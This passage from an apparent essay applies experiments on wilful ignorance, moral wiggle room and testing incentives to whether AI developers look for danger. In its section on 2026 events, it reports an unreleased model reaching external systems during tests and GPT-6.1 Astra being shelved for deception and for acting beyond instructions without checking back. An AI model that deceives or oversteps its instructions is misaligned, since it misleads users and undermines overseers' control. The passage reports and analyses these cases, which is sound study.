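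Owning shares, even in fossil-fuel companies, made people more favourable to climate action. Hanlon and colleagues combined beliefs about the climate, support for policy and a real donation into one index. At the end of the trial, owners of renewable shares scored 0.089 standard deviations higher on this index than people who received no shares, and owners of fossil-fuel shares scored 0.057 higher. These effects are small, but both are positive, and the researchers conclude that motivated belief is unlikely to explain them. Owning shares seems to have made people curious. They read more financial news and became better at judging how much carbon each company emitted, and those who had been most sceptical about climate action changed most.

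The trial seriously challenges the simple view that a stake in an industry leads people to deny its harms, but it is less of a challenge to the claim about costly safety measures. For the median participant, $100 was about 5% of their savings and other liquid assets, and from the fourth week the owners of fossil-fuel shares could swap them for renewable ones. Neither an oil company nor an AI company can change its business so easily. The participants also had much to learn about energy, whereas a developer already knows its business well. The safest reading is that a stake gives people a reason to find out more as well as a reason to avoid finding out, and that the first can be stronger when the stake is small and the subject unfamiliar.

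### Experiments on AI

Both sides of the argument over AI risk accuse each other of motivated belief. Some podcast guests studied by Koçak and colleagues said that researchers and institutions deny the danger because it is unsettling, and one said that talk of extinction stems from the status anxiety of prominent men in science, but none of them offered a test of these claims.

The most careful tests of motivated reasoning about AI come from Germany and concern public services. Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, gave 1,692 people invented figures on how satisfied citizens were with the handling of parking permits. In one version the figures were these (the last column, which participants had to work out for themselves, gives the answer):

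| Who handled the application | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised clerks | 348 | 98 | 78% |
| AI | 202 | 41 | 83% |

The AI did better, although the clerks had more satisfied customers in total. Other participants saw the numbers reversed, and a comparison group saw the same numbers under the neutral labels "Municipality A" and "Municipality B". In a second study, 2,464 people saw similar tables about self-driving cars and about predicting reoffending.

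With neutral labels, attitudes to AI made no difference to how well people read the parking table. With the real labels, participants were about 20 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to answer correctly when the right answer strongly suited their attitude to AI, and more than 20 points less likely when it strongly clashed. The results for self-driving cars were similar. For reoffending, accuracy fell when the right answer was unwelcome but did not rise when it was welcome. Support for stricter AI regulation had a much smaller and less consistent effect than attitudes to AI itself.

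Hemesath and Tepe did not vary what anyone stood to gain, so their studies show that attitudes affect how people interpret evidence, but not where those attitudes come from. The argument about prior beliefs also applies here. Only 52% of answers about parking permits were correct, barely better than chance, which suggests that many people could not work out the table. Someone who is stuck and thinks that AI usually performs badly may sensibly guess that it did so in this case too. AI company staff can read a table of this size, but safety evaluation results are often much harder to interpret.

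Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, came closer to measuring perceived danger. In July 2023 they gave 1,041 British adults three writing and reading tasks, randomly assigning some to use ChatGPT and the rest to work without it. Those in the ChatGPT group were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want government limits on it. This result is consistent with motivated belief, but also with ordinary learning. Participants had nothing to gain from AI being safe except the usefulness of the tool, and they may have found 20 minutes or so with a chatbot of that time reassuring.

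In a survey described by PsyPost, people with greater exposure to AI-related risk, estimated from their education and occupation, tended to see AI as riskier. People whose jobs are at stake may be exaggerating the danger, but they may equally have noticed something others have not.

No published experiment appears to have given people a randomly chosen stake in AI and then measured how dangerous they think it is. In the trial registered as *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, which ran from August to November 2026, participants reflected on different parts of their identity before dividing $100 among organisations that deal with the effects of AI. The trial varied how people thought of themselves but did not change their stakes in AI. A more direct test would not be difficult to design. Researchers could give people shares in AI companies, as Hanlon and colleagues did with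 energy, or give all readers the same warning about AI but pair it with a cheap remedy for some and a ruinously expensive one for others.

We also cannot assume that solution aversion works for AI as it does for the climate, where the two American parties have had decades to take sides. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, start from the observation that AI has not become a strongly polarising issue. Where voters have no settled political dislike of the remedies, they have less reason to doubt the problem, though a developer still has a reason to doubt it if the remedies would delay a release.

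### From the laboratory to companies and states

The finding most likely to apply to AI risk is that people can more easily believe what suits them when the evidence is unclear. It appears in the wheat charts, in all of Engelmann and colleagues' perceptual tasks, and in Haisley and Weber's lotteries with unknown odds. Evidence about catastrophic risk from AI is far less clear than the evidence in any of these experiments.

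Nobody knows how the size of the stake affects the bias. Mayraz ran two sessions with half the usual stake and found about half the usual bias, but two sessions were too few to rule out that the bias was unchanged. Engelmann and colleagues found that larger losses made people more anxious but not measurably more biased. So we can't assume that billions would shift a forecast of catastrophe far more than a few pounds can shift a forecast of wheat prices.

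Expertise does not seem to protect people reliably from motivated beliefs. Bénabou cites a study by Choi and Lou (2010), which found that mutual fund managers traded more boldly after a year of beating the market but no more cautiously after a bad one. They had strong financial reasons to learn from both, and their later results suffered. Managers in the mortgage business who bought houses at the top of the bubble are another example. Both groups were professionals making decisions with real money, though their interests were not randomly assigned.

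The work on accuracy payments gives only limited support to the idea that the largest developers will be more realistic because their own precautions matter more. Their mistakes would also do more damage. A leading developer does have the means to investigate, and in the fourth of Engelmann's experiments, higher pay for accuracy worked on the people who took the opportunity to look harder. A company that has a lot to lose from being wrong should therefore do better than most laboratory participants if its staff run the informative tests available to them.

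The finding that people bend their beliefs about losses more than about gains is harder to apply to AI developers. The evidence for bias is weak if a developer sees a successful release as a gain, but stronger if it is used to being ahead and sees delay as losing its position. The same company could move from one view to the other as its rivals catch up.

Companies and states also differ from laboratory participants because their judgments don't come from a single mind. Engelmann and colleagues found that some people were consistently more prone to wishful thinking than others, so a company's estimate of the risk may depend a good deal on who makes it and whom that person listens to. In a government, the officials who assess the risk seldom pay for safety measures themselves. The measures affect them instead through budgets, elections and the fortunes of domestic industry, and none of the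 experiments described here put participants in that position.

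## Why do people avoid finding out the harm they may do?

Most experiments on self-serving belief give everyone the evidence and measure how they interpret it. People can also protect a convenient belief by avoiding the evidence, as Rabin's rule-follower does by refusing a free test. Dana, Weber and Kuang put real people in a similar position in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). "Moral wiggle room" is their term for uncertainty about consequences that lets a person act selfishly and still feel decent.

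### A free click

Economists call the deciding player in these games a "dictator" because the other player, the receiver, has no say. Each dictator chose between option A, which paid the dictator $6 and an anonymous receiver $1, and option B, which paid each of them $5. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 74% chose the fair split.

Other dictators could see their own payoffs but not the receiver's, which were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped. If they were swapped, A was better for both players. The dictator could find out by clicking a button for free, and the receiver never learned whether the dictator had clicked. Of these dictators, 44% did not click, and 86% of those took the $6, accepting a 50% chance of leaving the receiver with $1. Among those who clicked and found that their interests conflicted with the receiver's, only 25% took the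 $6.

This is hard to explain if people care only about who gets what. Dana and van der Weele (2026), in *Willful ignorance*, start from the instrumental value of information, which is how much it improves a decision. Suppose a dictator values each dollar the receiver gets at *g* dollars of their own. When the payoffs conflict, the fair option is worth 5 + 5*g* and the selfish one 6 + *g*, so the dictator chooses fairly if *g* is above ¼. When the payoffs are hidden, taking the $6 without clicking to reveal them is worth 6 + 3*g* on average. Clicking and then choosing fairly is worth 5.5 + 5*g*, because the dictator gives up a dollar half the time and the receiver always gets $5. Clicking is therefore also better if *g* is above ¼. Everyone who would choose fairly when the payoffs are visible should click, so at most 26% should stay ignorant.

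Dana, Weber and Kuang conclude that many people are fair in the open version mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Spiekermann and Arne Weiss suggest, more charitably, that some people may sincerely follow a lenient rule under which fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know they would otherwise do harm. But Spiekermann also argues that people are obliged to inquire when the evidence is easy to get and could lead them to act better, and the evidence here could hardly be easier to get.

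### Two deciders and a clock

Dana, Weber and Kuang also tried two versions in which dictators knew every payoff but could avoid full responsibility. One had two dictators and one receiver, and Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) explains that the unequal split happened only if both dictators chose it, so either could guarantee the fair one. In the other version, a computer might cut the dictator off after a few seconds and pick an option at random. A receiver who got $1 could not tell whether the dictator or the computer was responsible.

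Regner (2016), in *Reciprocity under moral wiggle room*, compares the results across versions.

| Version | Chose the fair split | Avoided knowing or deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs in the open | 74% | not possible |
| Receiver's payoff hidden | 37.5% when interests conflicted | 44% did not click |
| Two deciders | 35% | not possible |
| Possible cut-off | about 35% | 24% ran out of time |

The last row appears to count people who ran out of time as not having chosen fairly. They had enough time to decide, and some probably let the computer decide for them.

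In the two-decider version, a dictator's choice matters only if the other dictator has chosen selfishly, and then it is the same choice as in the open version. Yet the share choosing selfishly rose from 26% to 65%. If dictators in pairs had behaved like single dictators, both would have chosen selfishly about 7% of the time. At 65% each, both do so 42% of the time, compared with 26% for a dictator deciding alone, so adding a second person who could prevent the harm left the receiver worse protected.

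Regner repeated the comparison with German students and found that 33% chose selfishly when deciding alone and 60% when deciding in pairs. That implies an unequal result in 36% of pairs, so the second decider again gave the receiver no extra protection. An AI release that needs approval from several executives is similar because any one of them can block it. Executives are not anonymous, though, and having to sign may restore some of the responsibility that was removed in the experiment.

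The effect does not depend on the receiver being a passive stranger. In Regner's main experiment, the receiver first had to trust the decider to share. Only 6% of deciders chose selfishly when acting alone, compared with 45% in pairs. In a second round, Regner found no clear differences between the versions, so the effect may fade with repetition. An earlier study by van der Weele and colleagues (2014) used the cut-off in a trust game and found no effect. Regner attributes this to the 62.5% of its participants who chose selfishly even in the open, which left few who could be tempted.

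### How often do people look away?

The hidden-payoff result has held up well. Larson and Capra (2009) repeated the experiment double-blind, so that the experimenters could not connect anyone with a choice. Only 22% chose selfishly when the payoffs were visible, but 53% left them hidden when they had the option. A wish to impress the experimenters therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people and found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their actions would affect others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid this information than when they were given it. That drop is substantial but less than half the one in the original experiment, so the famous figures from that experiment overstate the typical effect.

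The rate of ignorance also varies widely. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) covers 14 studies that used the original game. In these studies, 45% of 3,332 participants stayed ignorant, but the rate ranged from 16% to 73%. In a preliminary version of the meta-analysis, Vu's *Willful Ignorance*, the variation in choices could not be explained by country, whether participants were students or whether the study had been published.

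Incentives explain some of the variation in how often people avoid information. Grossman and Hua report that people avoid it less when it is cheap to acquire and when fairness costs them less. The second finding matters most for sincere free-riding, because it shows that the cost of doing the right thing affects whether people find out what the right thing is.

### Protecting a view of oneself

If people avoid information to keep a good opinion of themselves, it is odd that the method works, since they know they chose not to look. Grossman and van der Weele (2013), in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, offer an answer, which they later published as *Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions* (2017). Their model is one of self-signalling, meaning that people learn what kind of person they are from what they do, much as an outsider would. A person's payoff is

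a(θW − c) − kI + μE[θ]

Here *a* is 1 if the person does a good deed and 0 if not, and *c* is the deed's cost to them. *W* is the deed's benefit to others, which may turn out to be zero, and θ is how much the person cares about that benefit. *I* is 1 if they find out *W* before deciding and 0 if not, and *k* is the cost of finding out. The last term is self-image. E[θ] is how caring an observer would judge the person to be from what they knew and did, and μ is how much the person cares about that judgment. The observer can be the person's own later self.

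Suppose someone is considering a profitable act that has an even chance of harming others, and they would lose 10 by giving it up. Harming others counts as a loss of 4 to them, whether or not they know about the harm. Their self-image is worth 7 if they check whether the act is harmful and then do the right thing, 5 if they never check, and 0 if they knowingly do harm.

| Choice | Act is harmless | Act is harmful | Average |
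|---|---|---|---|
| Look, and give it up if harmful | 7 | 7 − 10 = −3 | 2 |
| Go ahead without looking | 5 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 3 |

If somebody told this person that the act was harmful, they would give it up, because −3 is better than the −4 they would get by knowingly going ahead. But they don't try to find out on their own, and they would even accept a loss of up to 1 to stay ignorant.

People who avoid finding out lose some self-respect, but less than they would by knowingly doing harm. In the model, only wholly selfish people knowingly do harm, so doing it marks a person as wholly selfish. Those who avoid finding out include many moderately decent people who would have behaved well had they known. Real observers seem to reason the same way. In one of Grossman and van der Weele's experiments, receivers rated a dictator who took the money in ignorance as more "social" than one who took it knowing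 the harm.

The excuse depends on what everyone else does. The same model has a second equilibrium in which people judge ignorance as harshly as possible, so nobody who cares about their image chooses it as long as finding out is easy. The judge in the trial of executives from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, encouraged this harsher view by telling jurors that they could treat a defendant who deliberately closed his eyes to the obvious as having known it.

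Grossman and van der Weele tested the model in two ways. First, they let some people reveal the receiver's payoffs before choosing, and others only after committing to a choice for each possible case. Information can only help with a decision if it comes beforehand, so people who care only about outcomes should look more often before choosing. Instead, 54% of participants stayed ignorant when they could look before choosing, compared with 26% when they could look only afterwards. People seem to have been curious about the payoffs once knowing them could no longer oblige them to do anything.

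Second, participants had to pay €0.50 to stay ignorant, and 12% did. Someone who merely couldn't be bothered to look would not pay to avoid looking. But 12% was only about four people, and the plausible range is 4% to 28%. The charge cut ignorance by more than half compared with a version in which both options were free. Most people therefore valued not knowing at less than €0.50, although they were choosing between payoffs of only €6 and €10.

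### Laziness, inattention and defaults

In the original game, doing nothing left a person ignorant, so some of the 44% who stayed ignorant may not have been looking for an excuse. Comparing people who chose to know with people who were told can test this. If people stayed ignorant by accident, the two groups should be equally generous, but if reluctant givers avoided the information, those who chose to know should be more generous. In the original experiment the groups were almost identical, with 75% and 74% choosing fairly, but Vu and colleagues found across many studies that people who chose to know were more generous.

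That comparison is evidence against pure accident, but it doesn't prove that people were looking for an excuse. Selfish people have no use for the information and may skip it without thinking about their self-image, which alone would make those who click a more generous group. But their skipping it would not reduce the total amount of fair behaviour, because they would have taken the money anyway. The 15.6-point drop means that some people who would have been fair if told also failed to look. They may have been protecting their self-image or not paying attention.

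Defaults clearly affect whether people stay ignorant. In a 2014 study, Zachary Grossman found that ignorance fell sharply when people had to choose whether to see the payoffs, and fell further when they would see them unless they opted out. But Larson and Capra also required people to choose, and about half stayed ignorant. Grossman and Hua add that people readily overcome a default of ignorance when ignorance no longer gives them an excuse.

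Inattention is a stronger alternative explanation. Christine Exley and Judd Kessler (2023) used a control condition in which avoiding the information did nothing for a person's self-image, but the decision was otherwise the same. Many people still avoided the information. According to Grossman and Hua's summary, Exley and Kessler concluded that image concerns explain some of the avoidance and that inattention also plays a large role. Katharina Momsen and Markus Ohndorf replied the same year that inattention alone cannot explain it. The 40% figure is therefore best read as an upper limit on deliberate avoidance.

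In newer work, *Willful Inattention* argues that people often deliberately keep their attention off something because focusing on it would feel bad, even when it would not change their beliefs, and that researchers have mistaken much of this for wilful ignorance. *The pain of suspecting and the comforts of knowing the worst*, a review of recent research, also treats avoidance as a way of managing emotion. It notes that people sometimes seek out distressing and useless information to end their uncertainty. These motives come from dread rather than from wanting permission to act selfishly.

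The difference affects the remedy. A default that displays the results should help people who were not paying attention. According to *Willful inattention* (2025), a separate review with nearly the same name, measures that reduce wilful inattention can discourage people who would otherwise have sought information, and vice versa. *Wigglers and the Willing* introduces a design that may help tell people apart. Each participant divides money between themselves and another person, then between two other people, and then under plausible deniability. Researchers can then measure how much wiggle room each individual uses, whereas most earlier studies could only compare groups.

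### Knowing the facts and bending the rule

People who cannot avoid a fact can still discount it. Exley's donors, for example, used a known risk as an excuse not to give, and the effect of bad feedback on Zimmermann's participants faded over time. *Partial ignorance* (2025) reviews the subtler ways people handle inconvenient information while behaving selfishly, and concludes that confronting them with it is not enough.

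Spiekermann separates facts about what an action will do from facts about which rule applies, and people can bend their beliefs about either. In an experiment by James Konow (2000), pairs of people stuffed the same number of envelopes, but the experimenter arbitrarily credited one person with more money per envelope. That person then divided the total and kept 59% on average. Next, the same people divided money between two strangers in an identical position, with nothing to gain for themselves, and many still favoured the stranger with the higher credit. People who had not first divided money for themselves split the strangers' money equally. The first group seems to have convinced themselves of a rule that suited them and then sincerely applied it to others.

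Cristina Bicchieri and Alex Chavez found a similar bias in beliefs about what other people accept. One player could offer another an equal split of $10, an $8–$2 split in their own favour, or a coin toss to decide between those splits. Of the players making the offer, 81% thought the coin toss was fair, compared with 51% of those receiving it. The players making the offer also estimated that 76% of receivers would call it fair.

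If safety test results were free and unavoidable, an AI developer could not protect a convenient belief by staying ignorant of them. But a developer that accepted a result could still come to believe that the industry's standards did not require it to act.

### What carries over to AI

These experiments involve strangers and small sums of money, usually under $10, and none involve AI. They cannot show what people would do if looking might mean losing a product launch. People avoid looking more often when fairness costs them more, which suggests more avoidance at higher stakes, but more harm also gives people a stronger reason to look. The players also know that there is an even chance of harm and exactly how large the harm would be. An AI developer knows neither, and its tests cost money and may not give a clear answer.

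Most participants came from Western countries and, according to Simply Psychology's *Choosing Not to Know May Undermine Altruism*, were typically between 22 and 38 years old. But Grossman and Hua cite a large cross-cultural study by Catherine Molho and colleagues (2025) that found wilful ignorance in many societies. They also list studies that found no effect, including one in Norway, and nobody has explained why.

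In a company, one person may decide whether to look, another may do the looking and a third may bear the blame. Grossman and van der Weele describe how Enron's top executives told the company's lawyers not to inquire into its accounting and later pleaded ignorance at trial. Fear of legal liability could explain this without any wish to feel decent, and it could also explain an AI company's choice not to run a test. People who prefer not to know may also seek out advisers who withhold the information, as they did in a laboratory market run by Ivan Soraperra and colleagues (2023).

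People occasionally avoid information for the opposite reason. Some participants in studies by Homayoon Moradi and by Serhiy Kandul and Ilana Ritov declined to look at payoffs so they would not be tempted to be less generous. Someone committed to AI safety might likewise avoid a test that could show that an expensive precaution is unnecessary. Grossman and Hua call this kind of ignorance rare and fragile, and it often disappears when the framing or incentives change slightly.

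## When does an AI developer gain by not looking for danger?

People in the moral wiggle room experiments could find out for free how their choices affected others, and only their own conscience obliged them to act on what they learned. An AI developer has to pay for its tests, and a bad result may force it to delay a release or expose it to a lawsuit. It can therefore have a purely financial reason not to look for danger, in addition to any wish to feel decent.

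### A test worth skipping

Suppose a test costs 1 and has a 20% chance of finding a danger. If it finds one, a binding rule makes the developer delay its release, which costs the developer 50. The delay averts harm worth 30 to the developer and 200 to outsiders. The value of the test is then

- to the developer: −1 + 0.2 × (30 − 50) = −5
- to society, including the developer: −1 + 0.2 × (30 + 200 − 50) = 35

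Without the binding duty to delay, a developer that found the danger would release the model anyway, because it would lose 50 by delaying and save only 30. The test would not change its decision, so the test would be worth −1, the amount spent on running it. The duty therefore makes looking for danger less attractive.

A penalty for not testing makes the developer test if it is above 5. If the developer has only a one-in-four chance of being caught, the penalty has to be above 20. Without the duty to delay, a penalty just above 1 would make the developer test, but it would ignore the result. Outsiders benefit only if the law requires both the test and the delay, or if something else changes the developer's incentives.

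| Rule | Value of the test to the developer |
|---|---|
| No duty to act on a finding | −1 |
| Duty to delay after a finding | −5 |
| Duty to delay, and a penalty of 10 for not testing | +5 |
| Developer pays for all harm to outsiders | +35 |
| Every model must be delayed unless a test clears it | +39 |

When the developer has to pay for outsiders' losses, it faces the same costs and benefits as society. It would test even if it had to pay only a little over 25 of the 200 that outsiders would lose. When every untested model must wait, skipping the test always costs 50, while testing costs 11 on average (1 for the test, plus a one-in-five chance of losing 50).

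These results depend on the probability, *q*, that the developer assigns to the test finding a danger. Under the duty to delay, the test is worth −1 − 20*q* to the developer and −1 + 180*q* to society. If *q* rises to 50%, those values become −11 and 89, so the more dangerous the model seems, the more the developer wants to avoid a test that everyone else wants it to run.

Full liability removes this conflict only for a developer that takes the danger seriously. A developer that has convinced itself that *q* is below about 0.6% will not pay for the test, even though it would have to pay for the harm. A penalty for not testing works on that developer too, and it can be smaller because an optimist expects the test to find nothing. Compulsory testing is therefore a better remedy for sincere free-riding than liability alone.

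A developer can skip the test without deceiving itself, but it should then go on believing that the chance of danger is 20%. It becomes a sincere free-rider if it treats the absence of bad results as a good result and comes to believe that the model is safe.

### When publishing results discourages tests

Economists studied this problem in ordinary products long before anyone applied it to AI. In *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1984; journal version 1985) made an early version of the argument that sellers have more reason to test when they can keep the results to themselves. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) develop it in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* for firms that must pay to learn how harmful their products are.

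A firm that can choose which test results to publish will publish good ones and withhold bad ones. Customers become suspicious of silent firms, but they cannot tell a firm that is hiding a bad result from one that never tested. Suppose a firm earns 110 if it shows that its product is safe, 70 if it shows that it is dangerous, and 100 if customers know that it has not tested. The chance of danger is again 20%. If the firm must publish its results, it earns 102 on average by testing, which is 2 more than it earns without testing. If it may stay silent, suppose suspicion lowers every silent firm's earnings to 95. The firm then earns 107 on average by testing, which is 12 more than it earns without testing. If the test costs 5, the firm will run it only if it is allowed to hide the result.

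Polinsky and Shavell find that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Compulsory disclosure gives customers more of what firms know, but firms know less. Compulsory disclosure would be clearly better if the government could also control how much firms test, but regulators don't know what each test would cost, and real requirements are narrow. American bicycle makers must test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers must test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke. A law that lists particular AI tests would similarly leave developers to look for other dangers only when it served their own interest.

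A developer can gain by not looking for danger even when tests are free. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal 2022) models a company and a regulator that both want to withdraw an unsafe product, but the regulator has the stricter standard. Suppose both think a drug is 85% likely to be safe. The regulator would withdraw it below 80%, and the company only below 40%. More studies might prove the drug dangerous, but they might also be inconclusive and lower the estimate to 70%. If the results are public, the regulator would then withdraw a drug the company still wants to sell, so the company may stop testing early. If it could test in private, it would keep testing and would withdraw the drug if it found clear proof of danger, which would leave both sides better off.

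Private testing helps only in some cases. When the two standards are close, the company tests just as much in public, and the regulator makes better decisions by seeing everything. If the company doesn't care whether the product is safe, privacy brings no benefit. An AI developer that asks to test in private therefore needs outsiders to believe that it would act on clear evidence. According to *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017), compulsory disclosure works less well when the seller knows more than the buyer even before investigating. This complication probably applies to AI.

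Ordering a company to test may not be enough either. Herresthal notes that drug companies often fail to carry out studies that regulators request after approving a drug. The regulator's main threat is to take the drug off the market, which may hurt patients. A government that relied on a widely used AI model might be just as reluctant to withdraw it.

### Liability and wilful blindness

Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) studies how liability affects testing. According to the summary of its results in Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (2014), a company has the right incentive to learn about risks under strict liability, where it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it was careless, and its incentive depends on the details of the rule.

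One such detail is whether courts treat a failure to test as careless. Suppose the developer in the example were liable only for dangers it knew about. If a test found a danger, the developer would delay rather than owe outsiders 200, but without a test it would owe nothing. The test would be worth −5, as it was under the duty to delay. If courts treated the failure to test as careless, skipping the test would expose the developer to an expected bill of 40, and the test would be worth 35.

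Insurance can weaken the incentive to investigate. Bajtelsmit and Thistle point out that a company that investigates may learn that it is expensive to insure, while one that stays ignorant can buy cover at the average price. A cautious company may prefer the certainty of that price. A company also cannot pay more in damages than it owns, and the damage from an AI catastrophe could exceed any developer's assets.

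Courts use the doctrine of wilful blindness to limit how far ignorance might be rewarded by laws that punish only people who knew what they were doing. The judge in the Enron case, for example, let jurors treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The US Supreme Court limited the doctrine to defendants who believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it, so recklessness and negligence are not enough.

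A developer that puts the chance of danger at 20% might not meet the first condition, and one that sincerely puts it at 1% would not. Not running a test may not count as a deliberate step, either. The doctrine is therefore better suited to strategic optimists, who privately suspect the truth, than to sincere free-riders. Negligence law can apply to both, because a court can consider what a reasonable developer would have checked.

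### What AI developers look for

The largest developers do test for some dangers that would fall mainly on outsiders. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which covers the most serious risks, OpenAI tracked whether models could help with biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research. In that version, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, saying it would handle it through other policies. That September, by contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks. The two companies have similar commercial interests, so those interests alone cannot explain why they chose differently.

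Developers also have some freedom to decide what counts as a danger. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit Californian and European law (OpenAI, 2026). According to this document, the company's own policy may define catastrophic risk differently from the law. This freedom can help a developer respond to new dangers before the law does, but it also lets the developer influence which findings would oblige it to act.

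*The Perils of Agency*, published in June 2026, describes interviews in which researchers asked 35 IBM developers who build AI agents to rank five risks to their product. Developers gave priority to risks that could harm the agent's performance (14 of the 35), put off users (13) or cause failures in live use (12). They seldom treated job losses or users' privacy as central concerns. This is roughly what the testing example predicts, because a developer has good reason to look for a danger that would mostly hurt its own product. Eleven developers also ranked risks partly by the penalties for breaking regulations.

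The study supports innocent explanations at least as much. Twenty-two developers said that safeguards added engineering costs, and nine had put off safety work for lack of time. Ten struggled to assess risks at all, and one developer of a legal agent said there was "almost no way" to tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. Some findings don't fit the idea that developers neglect risks because it is convenient. For example, one developer gave leaks of confidential data a higher priority because nobody fully understood how to prevent them, although an uncertain and possibly expensive remedy should tempt people to ignore the risk.

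These explanations also make sense in the testing example. If the test cost 40 instead of 1, it would be a loss for society as well as for the developer, and skipping it would be reasonable. If the test still cost 1 but was unreliable, giving a false alarm for one in ten harmless models, its value to the developer would fall from −5 to −9 because it would sometimes delay a safe product needlessly. But a developer that dislikes what a test might find can also use unreliability as a respectable reason to call the test immature, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether the developer is sincere.

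The interviews cannot separate these motives. They covered how developers rank and reduce risks they already recognise, and nobody in the study refused to run a test. The participants all had experience of dealing with risks, worked for one company and built products rather than frontier models. A better study would compare dangers that cost about the same to test for but would force very different delays if found. Cost, haste and immature methods should limit testing equally for short-delay and long-delay dangers, whereas strategic ignorance should mainly limit tests that could force a long delay.

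### Developers that looked and acted

Several events in 2026 are evidence against the idea that leading developers avoid bad news. In August, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal cybersecurity tests. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) while it strengthened its safeguards.

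On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back for directions. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), people had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help, so OpenAI gave up something valuable.

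OpenAI could have avoided this loss by testing less or explaining the results away, but it did neither. This is strong evidence that commercial pressure does not always prevent a developer from finding danger or acting on it. It is weaker evidence about dangers that mainly threaten outsiders. A model that deceives its users and oversteps its instructions is also a bad product, so releasing it may well have hurt OpenAI more than holding it back. The company had also launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, which probably made the delay easier to accept. The public learned of this case because OpenAI ran the tests, and a developer that had not run them would have had no such findings to announce.

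A developer can also reduce its temptation not to look by taking precautions before it has any results. In a December 2025 OpenAI announcement mainly about cybersecurity, Coulton (2025) reported that the company was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk. If a developer applies such precautions to every model until a test shows they are unnecessary, skipping the test no longer saves it money. The incentive to test is smaller when the precaution is cheaper than a delay. With safeguards that cost 10 instead of 50, the test in the example would be worth 7 to the developer instead of 39, which still makes it worth running.

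## How does denial spread among people who share a project?

When a developer ignores a warning about AI, the future looks worse to everyone who depends on its choices, and they may then be less willing to think about the warning themselves. Bénabou modelled this process in 2013 as groupthink, meaning shared denial of bad news among people whose outcomes depend on one another. Single-person models explain why one actor might avoid thinking about a warning, while Bénabou asks when that habit spreads to others and when it dies out.

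### A shared project and a piece of bad news

Several people share a project, and each can push ahead at a personal cost *c* or hold back. Each person later receives

θ × [α × own choice + (1 − α) × share of the others who pushed ahead]

where "own choice" is 1 for pushing ahead and 0 for holding back. The project's value, θ, is what each person gets if everybody pushes ahead. A fraction α of the result depends on the person's own choice, and the remaining 1 − α depends on what the others do.

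Everyone sees the same news before choosing whether to push ahead with the project. With probability *q* the news is good, and the project is worth θH on average. Otherwise it is bad, and the project is worth less, θL. People can accept bad news and hold back, or deny it, perhaps at a small mental cost *m*, and push ahead.

While they wait for the outcome, people also enjoy or dread what they expect. If later payoffs count in full, a person's total is

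result received + *s* × result expected − *c* (if they push ahead) − *m* (if they deny)

The weight *s* measures anticipatory utility, as it did for the five actors, but now covers hope as well as dread. A discount factor, δ, makes later payoffs count for less unless it is set to 1.

In Bénabou's central result, whether denial spreads depends on the sign of θL. If θL is negative, people who push ahead after bad news harm everyone else. The truth is then more painful for a realist surrounded by deniers than for one surrounded by realists, so denial is contagious. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". If θL is positive, other people's overoptimism benefits a person, which makes the bad news easier to accept, so denial limits itself.

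Self-limiting denial can even be useful. Suppose ten teams work on a safety technique and share the benefits equally, and disappointing news cuts the value of each team's work from 10 to 3. A team that accepts the news expects to get back only 0.3 for effort worth 0.5, so it free-rides, although its work would still be worth 3 to the ten teams together. A team that has not taken in the news still expects to get back 1, so it keeps contributing. Bénabou calls this kind of optimism group morale.

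### Ten developers

Suppose ten AI developers share the consequences of pushing ahead. There is a 90% chance of good news. If they all push ahead, each gains 10 after good news and loses 20 after bad news. Each developer's own choice accounts for a tenth of the result, and pushing ahead costs it 0.5. In symbols, *q* = 0.9, θH = 10, θL = −20, α = 0.1, *c* = 0.5, δ = 1 and *s* = 0.2, and *m* is too small to matter.

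The news is bad. A developer that denies it spends 0.5 and does itself 2 of damage, whatever the others do. The comfort it gets in return does depend on the others:

- If the other nine accept the news, nobody else pushes ahead and a realist has nothing to dread. A denier looks forward to a gain of 10, which is worth 2 in comfort.
- If the other nine deny the news, a realist knows that they are about to cost it 18. A denier that knows about the habit of denial cannot fully trust its memory of good news, so it expects 7 (90% of 10, minus 10% of 20). The difference of 25 between these expectations is worth 5 in comfort.

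| The other nine | Cost of denial | Comfort from denial | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
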